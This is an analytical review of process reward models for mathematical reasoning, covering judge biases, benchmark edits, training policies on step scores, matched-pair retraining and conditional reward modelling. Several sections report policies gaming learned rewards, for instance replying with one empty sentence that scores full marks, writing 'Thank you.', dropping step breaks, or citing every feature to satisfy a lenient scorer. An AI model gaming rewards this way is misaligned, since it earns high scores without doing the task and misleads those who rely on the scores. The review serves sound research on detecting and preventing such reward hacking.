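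Telling GPT-5-mini about its bias helped it reject fewer sound steps but hardly improved its ability to distinguish sound steps from unsound ones. Its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7% on a representative sample, but only from 57.1% to 58.3% on a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps. After this correction, its acceptance rate in the second half of solutions was still about 8.5 points too low. The bias also varies between judges. Before any correction, GLM-5.2's overall acceptance rate was only 1.4 points from the human rate.

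Such a judge could still create a position cue in a step classifier. If the training labels followed GPT-5-mini's pattern, sound steps would be marked wrong far more often near the end than near the beginning, and the classifier could learn to score late steps lower.

One could test for this directly by scoring the same independent step at several positions in a sound solution. In Ana's problem, "2 × 1 = 2" can come before or after "4 × 3 = 12" and is equally easy to check in both places. Neutral filler before it would move it further back without adding relevant mathematics. If the score then fell, that would suggest the cause was position or the extra text. Putting the error "2 × 1 = 3" at the same positions would show whether the classifier also becomes worse at separating right from wrong.

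## Training a language model to maximise the step score

A cue that moves a score by 0.01 hardly matters to someone grading a finished solution. It can matter much more when developers train a policy on the score, because training keeps shifting the policy towards whatever scores slightly higher. The usual objective rewards the score and penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* gives the policy that best balances the two:

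π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prefix, y is a possible next step, π₀ is the starting policy, r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. If two wordings of a step differ in score by 0.01 and β is 0.001, the best policy multiplies the starting policy's odds in favour of the higher-scoring wording by exp(10), or about 22,000. Real training stops long before it reaches the best policy, but it moves the model in the same direction.

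In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues measured how two classifiers respond to edited solutions, and then trained a policy on classifier scores.

### Edits that should lower the score

Their benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, applies eight kinds of edit to ProcessBench solutions. Four keep the meaning, and these barely moved the scores, whether they changed the wording, the length or the order of clauses within a step. The others break the link between question and solution or damage the reasoning. Here are the average changes for three of them, with standard deviations in brackets and invented examples from the pen problem:

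| Edit | Example | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated question | A question about ropes above the pen solution | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| New numbers in the question | "7 pens at 5 dollars each" above the old solution | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption in a step | "4 × 3 = 12. Assuming Ana pays with more than 30 dollars, we continue." | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |

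Deleting the question lowered the average score by 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. Both classifiers' scores changed more with new numbers than with an unrelated question, as Xu's team had found with a different Skywork classifier.

The paper's text is inconsistent with its table on unrelated questions. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with most of its score changes near −0.8, while Qwen largely fails to detect it, but the table shows a larger average drop for Qwen.

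The Qwen figures are compatible, because if most scores stay the same and a minority fall a long way, the most common change is zero and the average can still be −0.32. The Skywork figures are incompatible. With an average of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of the scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution (by Cantelli's inequality). There could be a small peak at −0.8, but that isn't reliable detection. If the two entries in that row were mixed up, swapping them would only raise the limit to 35%. The study therefore doesn't establish which classifier is better at noticing an unrelated question. The benchmark is public, so rescoring it would settle this.

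A milder conflict concerns false assumptions. One figure caption says that Qwen misses them, although its average score drop is 0.78. If each score either fell by 1 or stayed the same, Qwen would have missed about 22% of the false assumptions, which is a real weakness but far from a general failure to detect them.

Skywork's small drop of 0.15 may even be appropriate, because its scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. The solution still reaches it if no later step uses the false assumption.

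The team also searched for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions. This worked very well on a small Skywork classifier but weakly or not at all on the two larger models.

### Rising scores without right answers

For the training experiment, Tiwari's team started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, and problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for secondary-school students. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several solutions to the same problem and compares each reward R with the others:

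A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The classifier's score was the only reward. The team tracked final-answer accuracy but didn't train on it.

With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter classifier, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 AIME problems set each year. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

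The team reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the Skywork classifier had rewarded. The policy had not trained on these problems.

| Solutions | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered the score to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43%, of that gain. The team attributes the part removed to style and the remaining 0.226 to content.

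"Content" here means anything that rewording leaves unchanged, which could include the number of steps or the choice of formulas as well as better reasoning. So the share of the gain unrelated to correctness could be well above 43%.

Style may also account for less than 43% of the gain, because the team didn't reword the solutions from before training as a control. If rewording had lowered those solutions' scores by 0.05, to 0.196, the gain between reworded solutions would be 0.276, and style would account for only 30% of the original gain. In the PRM-BiasBench tests, rewording lowered Skywork's scores by 0.02 on average, which suggests a small correction. But those tests used the 7B classifier, and the training run used the 1.5B one. The smaller classifier may have been sensitive to wording all along, so we also can't conclude that training increased the effect of rewording from 0.02 to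 0.169.

### Why one empty sentence gets full marks

With the Qwen classifier, the policy eventually replied to every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The minimum rule, which Tiwari's team used for this classifier, allows this because it scores a reply by its lowest-scoring step. A one-step reply gets that step's score, and the sentence contains no error. Adding steps cannot raise the minimum and may lower it. If the classifier accepted each of the policy's steps 80% of the time, independently, a ten-step solution would have an 11% chance of avoiding rejection.

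A perfect step classifier would have the same problem:

| Reply to the pen problem | Step scores | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8; Answer: 8 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4 × 3 = 14; 20 − 14 = 6; Answer: 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| "Let's solve this step by step." | 1 | 1 |

The empty reply scores the same as the correct solution and higher than the wrong one. A policy that nearly always gets AIME problems wrong therefore scores higher by returning empty replies. This collapse is a failure of the reward, which doesn't require an answer, and it reveals little about which cues the classifier uses.

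A value estimate is harder to exploit in this way because the value of an opening sentence is roughly the policy's chance of solving the problem, which is close to zero here. This may be why the policy trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate wrong solutions instead of stopping.

### Do these classifiers detect fluency?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models work as "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. I think their results support a narrower conclusion.

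The paper's own edits are evidence against the broad claim that these models are fluency detectors. A fluency detector's scores should change with the wording, but rewording had little effect on either classifier. Putting new numbers in the question leaves the solution just as fluent, yet it lowered Qwen's score by 0.85. Qwen also gave full marks to a one-sentence reply that isn't a fluent piece of reasoning. The style result concerns only one small classifier.

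The policy was also too weak for these problems. GRPO learns from differences in score within a group, and when every solution in the group is wrong, a higher score can't reflect a right answer. It may reflect fewer mistakes, later mistakes or a shortcut cue. Near-zero accuracy is therefore to be expected even if the classifier rewarded somewhat better reasoning. The same policy can improve on problems it is able to solve some of the time. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, raised its accuracy by 5.6 points by training it with GRPO on final answers.

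The experiment does show that a high average score is no evidence of correct solutions once a policy has trained on that score. Repeating the run on problems that the policy solves about half the time would test the fluency claim, by showing whether polished wrong solutions still score higher than plain correct ones.

### Crediting the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes PURE, an earlier attempt to make this kind of training work by changing how a policy gets credit for its steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. PURE instead credits every step up to the worst one with the worst step's score, and gives later steps no credit.

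Here is the difference on a flawed pen solution, with invented scores. (In PURE, wrong steps can have negative scores.)

| Line | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "First, find the cost of the pens." | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| "Then subtract it from what Ana paid." | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 × 3 = 14, so 20 − 14 = 6 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Answer: 6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

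With the sum, training makes the two planning lines more likely and the calculation less likely, so the policy learns to plan and never calculate, as Cheng's team observed. With the minimum, training makes the planning lines less likely too, because they led to the error.

In practice, the method multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

rᵢ\* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

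With T = 0.1, the lowest score gets almost all the weight, and the example's credits are within 0.01 of those in the last column.

Cheng and colleagues trained their own classifier on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems from MATH. Training to maximise the sum of the step scores collapsed at step 25. Training to maximise the minimum step score went well until step 270, when accuracy dropped sharply while the classifier's reward kept rising. By then the policy was writing replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The researchers consider this inevitable for a classifier that is given only the prefix, because it scores a harmless line without any information about whether more follows.

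The policy in PURE took longer to fail than the one in Tiwari's experiment, although both were trained on the minimum step score. One likely reason is that PURE's model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, already solved 71.8% of MATH-500, so real attempts often scored well and an empty reply had less of an advantage. The classifiers and training settings also differed.

PURE's remedy was to add checked answers for a random tenth of the problems, about 800, with a reward of 1 for a correct one. An earlier write-up by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) reports that this kept training stable for 500 steps. The final accuracies, averaged over five benchmarks, were:

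| Reward | All five benchmarks | Without AMC23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Checked answers only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Classifier only | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Classifier, plus checked answers for a tenth | 53.3% | 46.0% |

The mixed reward's lead on this policy comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the policy solved nine more problems with it than with either alternative. The mixed reward also led on two other starting policies, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than the headline figure. The scores are from the best saved version of each policy, so the classifier-only result doesn't include the later collapse.

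Checking final answers didn't always prevent a collapse. When the team doubled the weight of the classifier's scores for another 7B policy, training failed at step 365. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so they passed the answer check, and the classifier didn't penalise the repetition. The collapse came only five updates after the first signs.

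### Later results with stronger policies

In May 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues reran PURE with two classifiers that shared a base model and training solutions. They trained one on PRM800K's human labels. The other learned without labels, by finding error positions that a language model considered plausible. With the classifier's score as the only reward, the runs went as follows:

| Policy | Human-labelled classifier | Classifier trained without labels |
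| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred steps | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 steps | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed around step 30 | Collapsed around step 100 |

A stronger policy does not necessarily take longer to collapse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed much sooner than its 1.5B relative. It also collapsed much sooner than it had in Cheng's experiment, although both experiments used a classifier trained on human labels from PRM800K. Gadetsky's team used twice the learning rate for classifier-only training, which may explain some of the difference.

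A difference in learning rate can't explain why the mixed reward also failed, because both teams used the same rate for it. Gadetsky's team included checked answers for 10% of the data, as PURE recommends. With the classifier trained on human labels, at least one run still collapsed on each of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the policies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed too fast to evaluate. Including checked answers for 10% of the data therefore doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

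In settings where the policy did not exploit it, the classifier trained without labels brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to an average of 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% for training with checked answers alone. Yet its ProcessBench F1 averages only about 48, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Tiwari's policy exploited within 100 steps, scores 73.5. How well a classifier finds errors in ordinary solutions is evidently a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation in training. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why their classifier is more robust.

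Policies can also exploit the way a program divides their solutions into steps. Cheng's team saw one policy stop using the blank lines that separated steps, so a whole solution counted as a single step. *ExpRL* (2026) reports something similar for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which normally divides its solutions with several headings. After training with step rewards and a length penalty, many of its solutions had one heading or none. The number of headings varied much more in a related model trained without the penalty, and the paper attributes the change mainly to combining step rewards with the penalty.

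The way a solution is divided into steps strongly affects training, even when the policy does not learn to change the divisions. *PRPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a mixture of final-answer rewards and scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Accuracy on MATH was 64.4% with boundaries placed where the policy was uncertain about the next word, 29.8% with evenly spaced boundaries and 2.4% with random ones. Random boundaries can fall in the middle of a formula, producing steps unlike those the classifier normally scores.

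Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, use a simple rule that can block the empty reply: a solution gets no reward unless it has exactly one boxed answer and nothing after it. Their reward model writes out its judgments instead of giving only numbers. Training with it brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking answers. The rule doesn't stop a policy from boxing a wrong answer after convincing but invalid steps, so the reward model still has to judge the steps well.

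*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a different kind of grader, a language model that answers questions about each solution. Without any true answers, the policy eventually learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the grader the true answer on 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented this. The result may differ from Gadetsky's because this grader reads the whole solution.

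### When the true score is known

In most of these experiments, nobody knows the correct score for each step, so it is hard to tell which flaw in the scorer caused the damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by having a 4-billion-parameter policy explain why a small access-control program allowed or blocked a request. A computer can work out exactly which features of the request decided the outcome, so the researchers could compare flawed scorers with a perfect one.

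One flawed scorer checked whether the cited features were enough to justify the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant extras. The policy learned to cite nearly every feature, and its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871. Another scorer confused closely related features but did little harm, because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

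These scorers were hand-written programs, so the result applies to step classifiers only by analogy. But it fits the collapses above, in which the policies exploited scoring that was lenient towards something easy to do, such as adding irrelevant reasons or stopping after the first line.

Accuracy can also fall when the step scores don't come from a learned classifier. Singh and colleagues rewarded parts of a solution according to how much they raised the measured success rate of fresh continuations. At low weights this did about as well as rewarding final answers alone, but at a high weight accuracy dropped from 25% to 12%, even though the reward still favoured higher accuracy. It therefore makes sense to repeat a run with a smaller weight on the step scores before attributing a collapse to a shortcut cue.

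## Retraining on pairs that differ at one step

A policy in training can exploit any cue that raises the score, including cues that nobody has noticed. *CoLD* corrects for one cue, length, which its designers already suspected. Training on matched pairs is meant to counter many cues at once. If a valid step and an invalid step have the same prefix, position, length and style, a classifier can't use any of those features to distinguish them.

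### What matching can remove

Suppose a classifier's score is r = a·v + b·ℓ, where v is 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one, and ℓ is the step's length. Training uses the ranking loss −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the score of the valid step in a pair and r⁻ is the score of the invalid one. If the two steps are equally long, the length terms cancel and r⁺ − r⁻ = a, so training can lower the loss only by increasing a, the weight on validity.

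If both steps in a pair have the same length, the classifier's weight on length, b, drops out of the difference between their scores. Training on such pairs gives the classifier no reason to learn a preference for length, but it also doesn't reduce one the classifier already has. Removing an existing preference requires pairs whose lengths differ in a way unrelated to validity. If the valid step is longer by d in half of the pairs and shorter by d in the other half, the score differences are a + bd and a − bd, where a is the contribution from validity, and the average loss is lowest when b = 0.

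Earlier papers have proposed comparing steps that share a prefix. *GRACE* (2023) tried three losses for a step classifier on grade-school problems, and cross-entropy did worse than the two that compare steps. *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning* (2024) took its pairs from the branches of a search tree. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) described a pairwise loss but used ordinary soft labels for its main results. Steps that share a prefix have the same question, difficulty and position, but they can still differ in length and wording.

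Formal problems allow more control. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* uses puzzles such as rearranging stacked blocks, where a program can score several moves from the same state. An impossible move gets 0 and an optimal one gets 1, but a legal detour gets 0.75, so the labels mix validity with progress. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses verification tools to label errors in formal reasoning. Classifiers trained on those labels also improved on ordinary mathematics and logic problems.

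### Proofs with one inserted error

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, build both members of each pair themselves. In an invented three-step example, the starting fact is that Ana did not take the bus, and the goal is to show that she missed the sale.

| Step | Rule | Valid chain | Corrupted chain | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | She took the bus or walked, but not both | She walked | She walked | 1, 1 |
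| 2 | She walked or arrived early, but not both | She did not arrive early | She arrived early | 1, 0 |
| 3 | She arrived early or missed the sale, but not both | She missed the sale | She did not miss the sale | 1, 0 |

The method works as follows:

1. Build the valid chain backwards from the goal, using a symbolic prover to check that each step follows.
2. Choose a step and an error that suits its rule. In step 2, the error ignores "but not both".
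3. Check that the new conclusion doesn't follow from the prefix. Here the rule implies the opposite, so the error is genuine.
4. Recompute the later steps as if the wrong conclusion were true.
5. Have a language model put both chains into English, with the same names and the same sentence for each fact.

In about a fifth of the 20,000 training examples, the error is in the structure of the argument. The chain uses a rule backwards, is circular, repeats a step or omits a necessary one. The conclusion of such a step may still be true, so the program checks the order and direction of the reasoning instead. In one published example, the corrupted chain omits a necessary step but reaches the same conclusion as the valid chain. Training a classifier not to rely on the answer requires examples like this, in which invalid reasoning leads to a correct answer.

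Chi and Wang also try to avoid the telltale wording that appears in some PRMBench errors. Their translation prompt bans words such as "mistake", "invalid" and "unsupported".

### Cues that remain in the corrupted chains

Even when the wording is carefully matched, a wrong conclusion can reveal which chain is corrupted. During training, the classifier's input includes the goal, which is the valid chain's conclusion. In the example, the goal is "Ana missed the sale", and the corrupted chain ends with "She did not miss the sale". A classifier can reject that line by comparing it with the goal, without following the reasoning. In one of Chi and Wang's published examples, the error is also in the last step and directly contradicts the goal. Training on this data could therefore teach the classifier to check answers, although chains that reach the goal through a structural error counteract this.

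Whether a conclusion is affirmative or negative may also hint at whether it is correct. When an error treats "one or the other, but not both" as allowing both, the corrupted conclusion is always affirmative and the valid one is always negative. Errors of this type make up 18.0% of the training set. If the other errors were evenly split between affirmative and negative conclusions, 59% of the first wrong steps would have an affirmative conclusion, which would give a classifier a small advantage without checking the reasoning.

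Position is a bigger problem because Chi and Wang label every step from the first error onwards as wrong. If first errors were spread evenly over seven-step chains, only 7% of first steps would be labelled wrong, compared with 50% of last steps. Each pair matches position at the step where its chains diverge, but the labels aren't balanced by position across the whole dataset.

The loss determines whether this matters. The paper describes a ranking loss over the scores for the words "true" and "false". If the loss compares those two words for a single step, it is mathematically the same as cross-entropy and never compares a valid step with its invalid partner. The model could then use position as a cue. Comparing the two chains only at the step where they diverge would prevent this.

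The later steps are still useful, however. In most of the inserted errors, the rule and conclusion of a single step conflict, so a classifier can detect the error without the prefix. But step 3 of the corrupted chain follows correctly from "She arrived early", so to reject it, a classifier has to detect that the earlier line was wrong, or rely on position or the goal.

### Small gains in logic and weak transfer to mathematics

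Chi and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on these chains and used them to choose among eight solutions on seven logic benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy:

| Method of selection | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best comparison model adapted to other data | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Trained on the paired chains | 0.591 | 0.615 |

The gains over the base models are clear, but the gains over the adapted models are only 0.016 and 0.005. For Llama, a plain majority vote may do better than the trained classifier. The paper lists the vote's average as 0.574, but the seven benchmark scores beside it average 0.609. At least one of those entries must be wrong, because on one benchmark the vote is correct on more problems than have a correct answer among the eight candidates. For Qwen, the trained classifier scores well above the vote, which averages 0.540.

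On ProcessBench, the Llama model's average F1 rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The training data contains no mathematics, so this gain is transfer, but 19.2 is still very low. A model that accepted 90% of sound solutions and found the first error in 11% of flawed ones would score about the same. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, a mathematics classifier built on a Llama model of the same size, scores 26.6, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 73.5.

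It is also unclear how well the trained classifiers find the inserted errors. Chi and Wang used accuracy at locating the first error to decide which version of each classifier to keep, but they published that figure only for five general language models. The best of these, Gemini 3.1, judged 94.1% of steps correctly and located the first error in 82.5% of chains. Chi and Wang take this gap as evidence that locating the first error is a harder skill than judging steps, but the gap could arise without any difference in skill. To locate an error at step five, a model has to judge all five steps correctly, and at 94.1% accuracy per step it would do so about 74% of the time (0.941⁵) if its mistakes were independent.

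### Why classifiers accept plausible wrong steps

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues start from a classifier that already works well on mathematics. They are concerned with its false-positive rate, the share of wrong steps it accepts. On PRMBench, this rate is 69.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 49.1% for ThinkPRM-7B, which writes out its reasoning first.

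They trace this to the imbalance in the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of full solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. If labellers approve four steps and stop at a wrong fifth, 80% of the step labels are "correct" even though the solution is wrong.

A classifier trained with cross-entropy should score a step at about 0.73, the average label, when it can't tell whether the step is right. The usual cutoff is 0.5, so the classifier accepts every wrong step that it can't distinguish from a right one. Ranking avoids this because every pair contains one right step and one wrong step.

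Imbalance probably isn't the whole explanation. The Qwen classifier learned from its own team's filtered labels, so PRM800K's proportions don't directly explain its errors. Agrawal's team also retrained it on equal numbers of right and wrong steps. The false-positive rate fell only to 67.3% with an ordinary pointwise loss, which judges each step separately, and to 61.8% with the ranking loss on the same steps. Balancing the labels therefore did little by itself, at least for a classifier that was already trained.

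### PRISM's pairs

The retraining method, PRISM, applies the same ranking loss, −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), to a correct and an incorrect next step that share a prefix. If the correct step scores 0.85 and the incorrect one 0.80, cross-entropy pushes the incorrect score strongly towards 0. The ranking loss only widens the gap, because the correct step already scores higher. The right order is enough for a search that follows the highest-scoring step, but an incorrect step at 0.80 would still pass a cutoff of 0.5.

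PRM800K's human labels yield about 26,000 pairs. PRISM expands these to about 220,000 by "temporal lookahead", which takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong next step. The later step is relevant and often true, so a classifier has to detect that it comes too early and can't reject it for being off topic or badly written.

Sometimes the step doesn't come too early. In the version of the pen problem where Ana also buys notebooks, the solution begins with 4 × 3 = 12. These are the later steps that could serve as "wrong" alternatives to it:

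| Later step | Valid as a first step? |
| --- | --- |
| 2 × 1 = 2 | Yes, because it doesn't depend on the pens |
| 12 + 2 = 14 | No, because nothing has established the 12 or the 2 |
| 20 − 14 = 6 | No, because nothing has established the 14 |

The paper describes no check for independent steps like the first one. Training on such pairs would teach a classifier to prefer one valid order over another. Later steps may also look different from earlier ones, for instance because they state an answer, so the classifier could learn to mark steps that look like endings as wrong. Nearly nine in ten of the 220,000 pairs come from lookahead.

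PRISM then sorts the pairs by the gap between the classifier's current scores for the two steps. Training starts with gaps of 0.5 to 1 and moves down in stages to gaps of 0.1 to 0.2. This schedule changes only the order of the pairs and does not vary a margin in the loss.

PRISM also discards every pair that the classifier ranks in the wrong order, because such pairs make training unstable. Discarding them is a serious weakness if the aim is to remove a shortcut, because they include the pairs in which the shortcut misled the classifier. After sorting, about 12,000 of the human-labelled pairs remain, or 132,000 with lookahead.

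Suppose the valid step is longer in half of 1,000 pairs. A classifier that favors longer steps ranks 95% of pairs correctly when the valid step is longer, but only 75% when the invalid step is longer. Discarding the pairs it misranks leaves 475 of the first kind and 375 of the second. The valid step is longer in 56% of the remaining pairs, so filtering has made length a cue for validity.

### Better on PRMBench, no better on ProcessBench

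These are the PRMBench results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before retraining and with different parts of the method:

| Version | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps accepted | PRMScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining | 69.3% | 95.4% | 65.5 |
| Ranking loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 92.4% | 67.0 |
| Ranking loss and sorted pairs, 12,000 pairs | 60.6% | 92.8% | 67.3 |
| Pointwise loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 94.0% | 65.6 |
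| Full PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 87.3% | 68.0 |

The ranking loss matters most, and the extra pairs help only when combined with it. Sorting the pairs adds little, and other ways of dividing them into stages give similar final scores. The same pattern appears in ReasonEval-7B, whose false-positive rate falls from 78.8% to 61.7%.

PRISM makes the classifier accept fewer wrong steps but reject more right ones. Among 1,000 PRMBench steps, about 160 of them wrong, the original classifier would accept 111 wrong steps and reject 39 right ones. After PRISM, it would accept 75 wrong steps and reject 107 right ones, raising its total mistakes from 150 to 182. Agrawal's team considers this worthwhile because accepting a wrong step does more harm in search and training than rejecting a right one. They also compared the two versions at many cutoffs and found that PRISM did better, so it did more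 than make the classifier stricter.

The score for circular arguments rose from 55.0 to 66.0, the largest gain of any error type, and the score for missing conditions rose from 57.7 to 62.4. Both kinds of error depend on context, so lookahead may have taught the classifier to use more context. The score for confident falsehoods fell from 78.5 to 75.6.

*PRMBench* and PRISM's training pairs both draw on PRM800K, but familiarity with that data probably explains little of the gain, because the pointwise version trained on the same pairs and gained only 0.1.

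The retrained classifier did slightly worse on ProcessBench, whose errors arose naturally, with average F1 falling from about 73 to 72. On OlympiadBench, it found the first error in 58.5% of flawed solutions, up from 54.6%, but accepted only 72.6% of sound ones, down from 85.5%. The improvement on PRMBench may therefore be partly specific to inserted errors.

Accuracy on competition mathematics and programming problems rose when PRISM, the retrained classifier, guided a search or weighted a vote. The team also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on each classifier's scores. The policy trained with PRISM solved 42.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 31.2% for the one trained with the original, but did slightly worse on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The paper doesn't give the policy's accuracy before training, so the 42.5% could be an improvement or a smaller drop than the original classifier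 caused.

### An opponent that writes the wrong steps

If inserted errors leave traces, one remedy is to have a second model remove them. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator to rewrite correct steps from MATH solutions into wrong ones that the classifier accepts. The generator receives a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the classifier accepts, 0 for one it rejects, and −1 for a step that is still correct. The classifier meanwhile trains on an equal mix of original and rewritten steps. Any trace that lets the classifier spot a rewritten step reduces the generator's reward, so the generator should learn to avoid it.

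A program compares the wording, numbers and operations of each rewritten step with a reference solution to decide whether the step is wrong. The weakness of this check is that it may mark a valid step wrong because the generator wrote it in an unusual way. The generator then earns a point, and the classifier learns to reject valid rewording.

Juneja and colleagues report that solvers were 3.4 points more accurate when guided by their classifier than by the best earlier trained model. Averaging the printed scores on the five mathematics benchmarks equally gives a gain of 2.3 points. In one calculus problem, their classifier rejected an invalid cancellation that led to the right answer, while the earlier model accepted it. Their classifier still failed to flag solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions.

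### Rerunning the edits

Neither Chi and Wang nor Agrawal's team reports how the retrained classifiers respond to the edits that exposed the cues. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a step classifier on matched pairs and then tested it on those edits. *EST-PRM* tested only released models and left learned defences to later work.

The training data does suggest what such a test might find:

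| Edit | Paired proofs | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reword a valid step | Little reason to improve, since both chains share their wording | No pairs that differ only in wording |
| Add a restatement | Score should fall, since repeated steps count as errors | Score may fall, since the classifier is stricter on PRMBench's redundant steps |
| Move an independent step | Little reason to change, since both chains keep their order | Could get worse, since lookahead can label such a step wrong |
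| Swap the question | No examples with a wrong goal | No examples with a wrong question |

The last row matters most for classifiers like the medical one, whose verdicts nearly all stayed the same when the question changed. If both steps in a pair always come with the right question, a classifier can often rank them using only the earlier steps.

Work on other reward models offers ways to fill these gaps. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds training pairs in which both answers are matched with an unrelated question and labeled a tie, so that the model learns not to reward style when neither answer addresses the question. Step classifiers could be trained similarly on pairs of steps placed under an unrelated question. The paper also warns that an edit meant to change one relevant property can change irrelevant ones too.

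*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports both halves of the experiment for models that score a robot's behaviour against a written instruction. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases of the instruction helped only partly. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more consistent and more accurate under all three kinds of rewriting.

*DynaCF* (2026) rewords the better response but not the worse one, then measures how much the gap between their scores changes and whether their order flips. This measure would also suit step pairs. In PRISM, it would mean rewording the valid step in each pair and counting the flips before and after retraining. Counting flips on the discarded pairs too would show whether training only on pairs the classifier already ranked correctly had left its old preferences in place.

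## Tying each step's score to the final answer on purpose

Matched pairs are meant to make a classifier judge the step itself and ignore whether the solution will reach a correct answer. Some researchers want nearly the opposite. They think a step's score should predict whether the final answer is correct, and that existing classifiers go wrong because they predict this inconsistently.

The best argument for tying step scores to the final answer comes from search. A program that builds solutions step by step has to decide which partial solutions to continue, and validity alone is a poor guide. In the pen problem, "20 dollars would buy 6 pens, with 2 dollars left over" and "4 × 3 = 12" are both valid first steps, so a perfect step classifier scores both at 1. If the policy finishes correctly 60% of the time from the first and 95% from the second, a value estimator scores the second higher.

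Reinforcement learning also needs step scores that are tied to the final answer. A policy rewarded for every valid step can collect reward by writing true statements that never lead to an answer. If the reward is instead how much each step changes the chance of success, those statements earn nothing.

The complaint about inconsistency concerns the training loss. An ordinary step classifier takes the whole prefix as input, but cross-entropy treats each score as a separate prediction, so the scores in one solution can run 0.9, 0.3, 0.8. The rise from 0.3 to 0.8 is odd if each score is the probability that the prefix contains no error, since later steps can't remove an earlier error.

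### Conditional Reward Modeling

*Linking Process to Outcome* proposes a method called Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). It defines a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer, and z as the first step that enters such a state. For each step t, the model outputs

h(t) = Pr(z = t | z ≥ t)

which is the probability that step t ruins the solution, given that no earlier step did. The probability that the solution is still intact after step t is then

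S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

S(T), where T is the last step, is the estimated probability that the final answer is right. Unlike scores trained on Monte Carlo labels, these factors can be multiplied without double counting, because each one is conditional on the earlier steps being fine.

The reward for a step is the change in the logarithm of S:

r(t) = log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t))

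The rewards for a whole solution add up to log S(T), so each one is that step's share of the final prediction.

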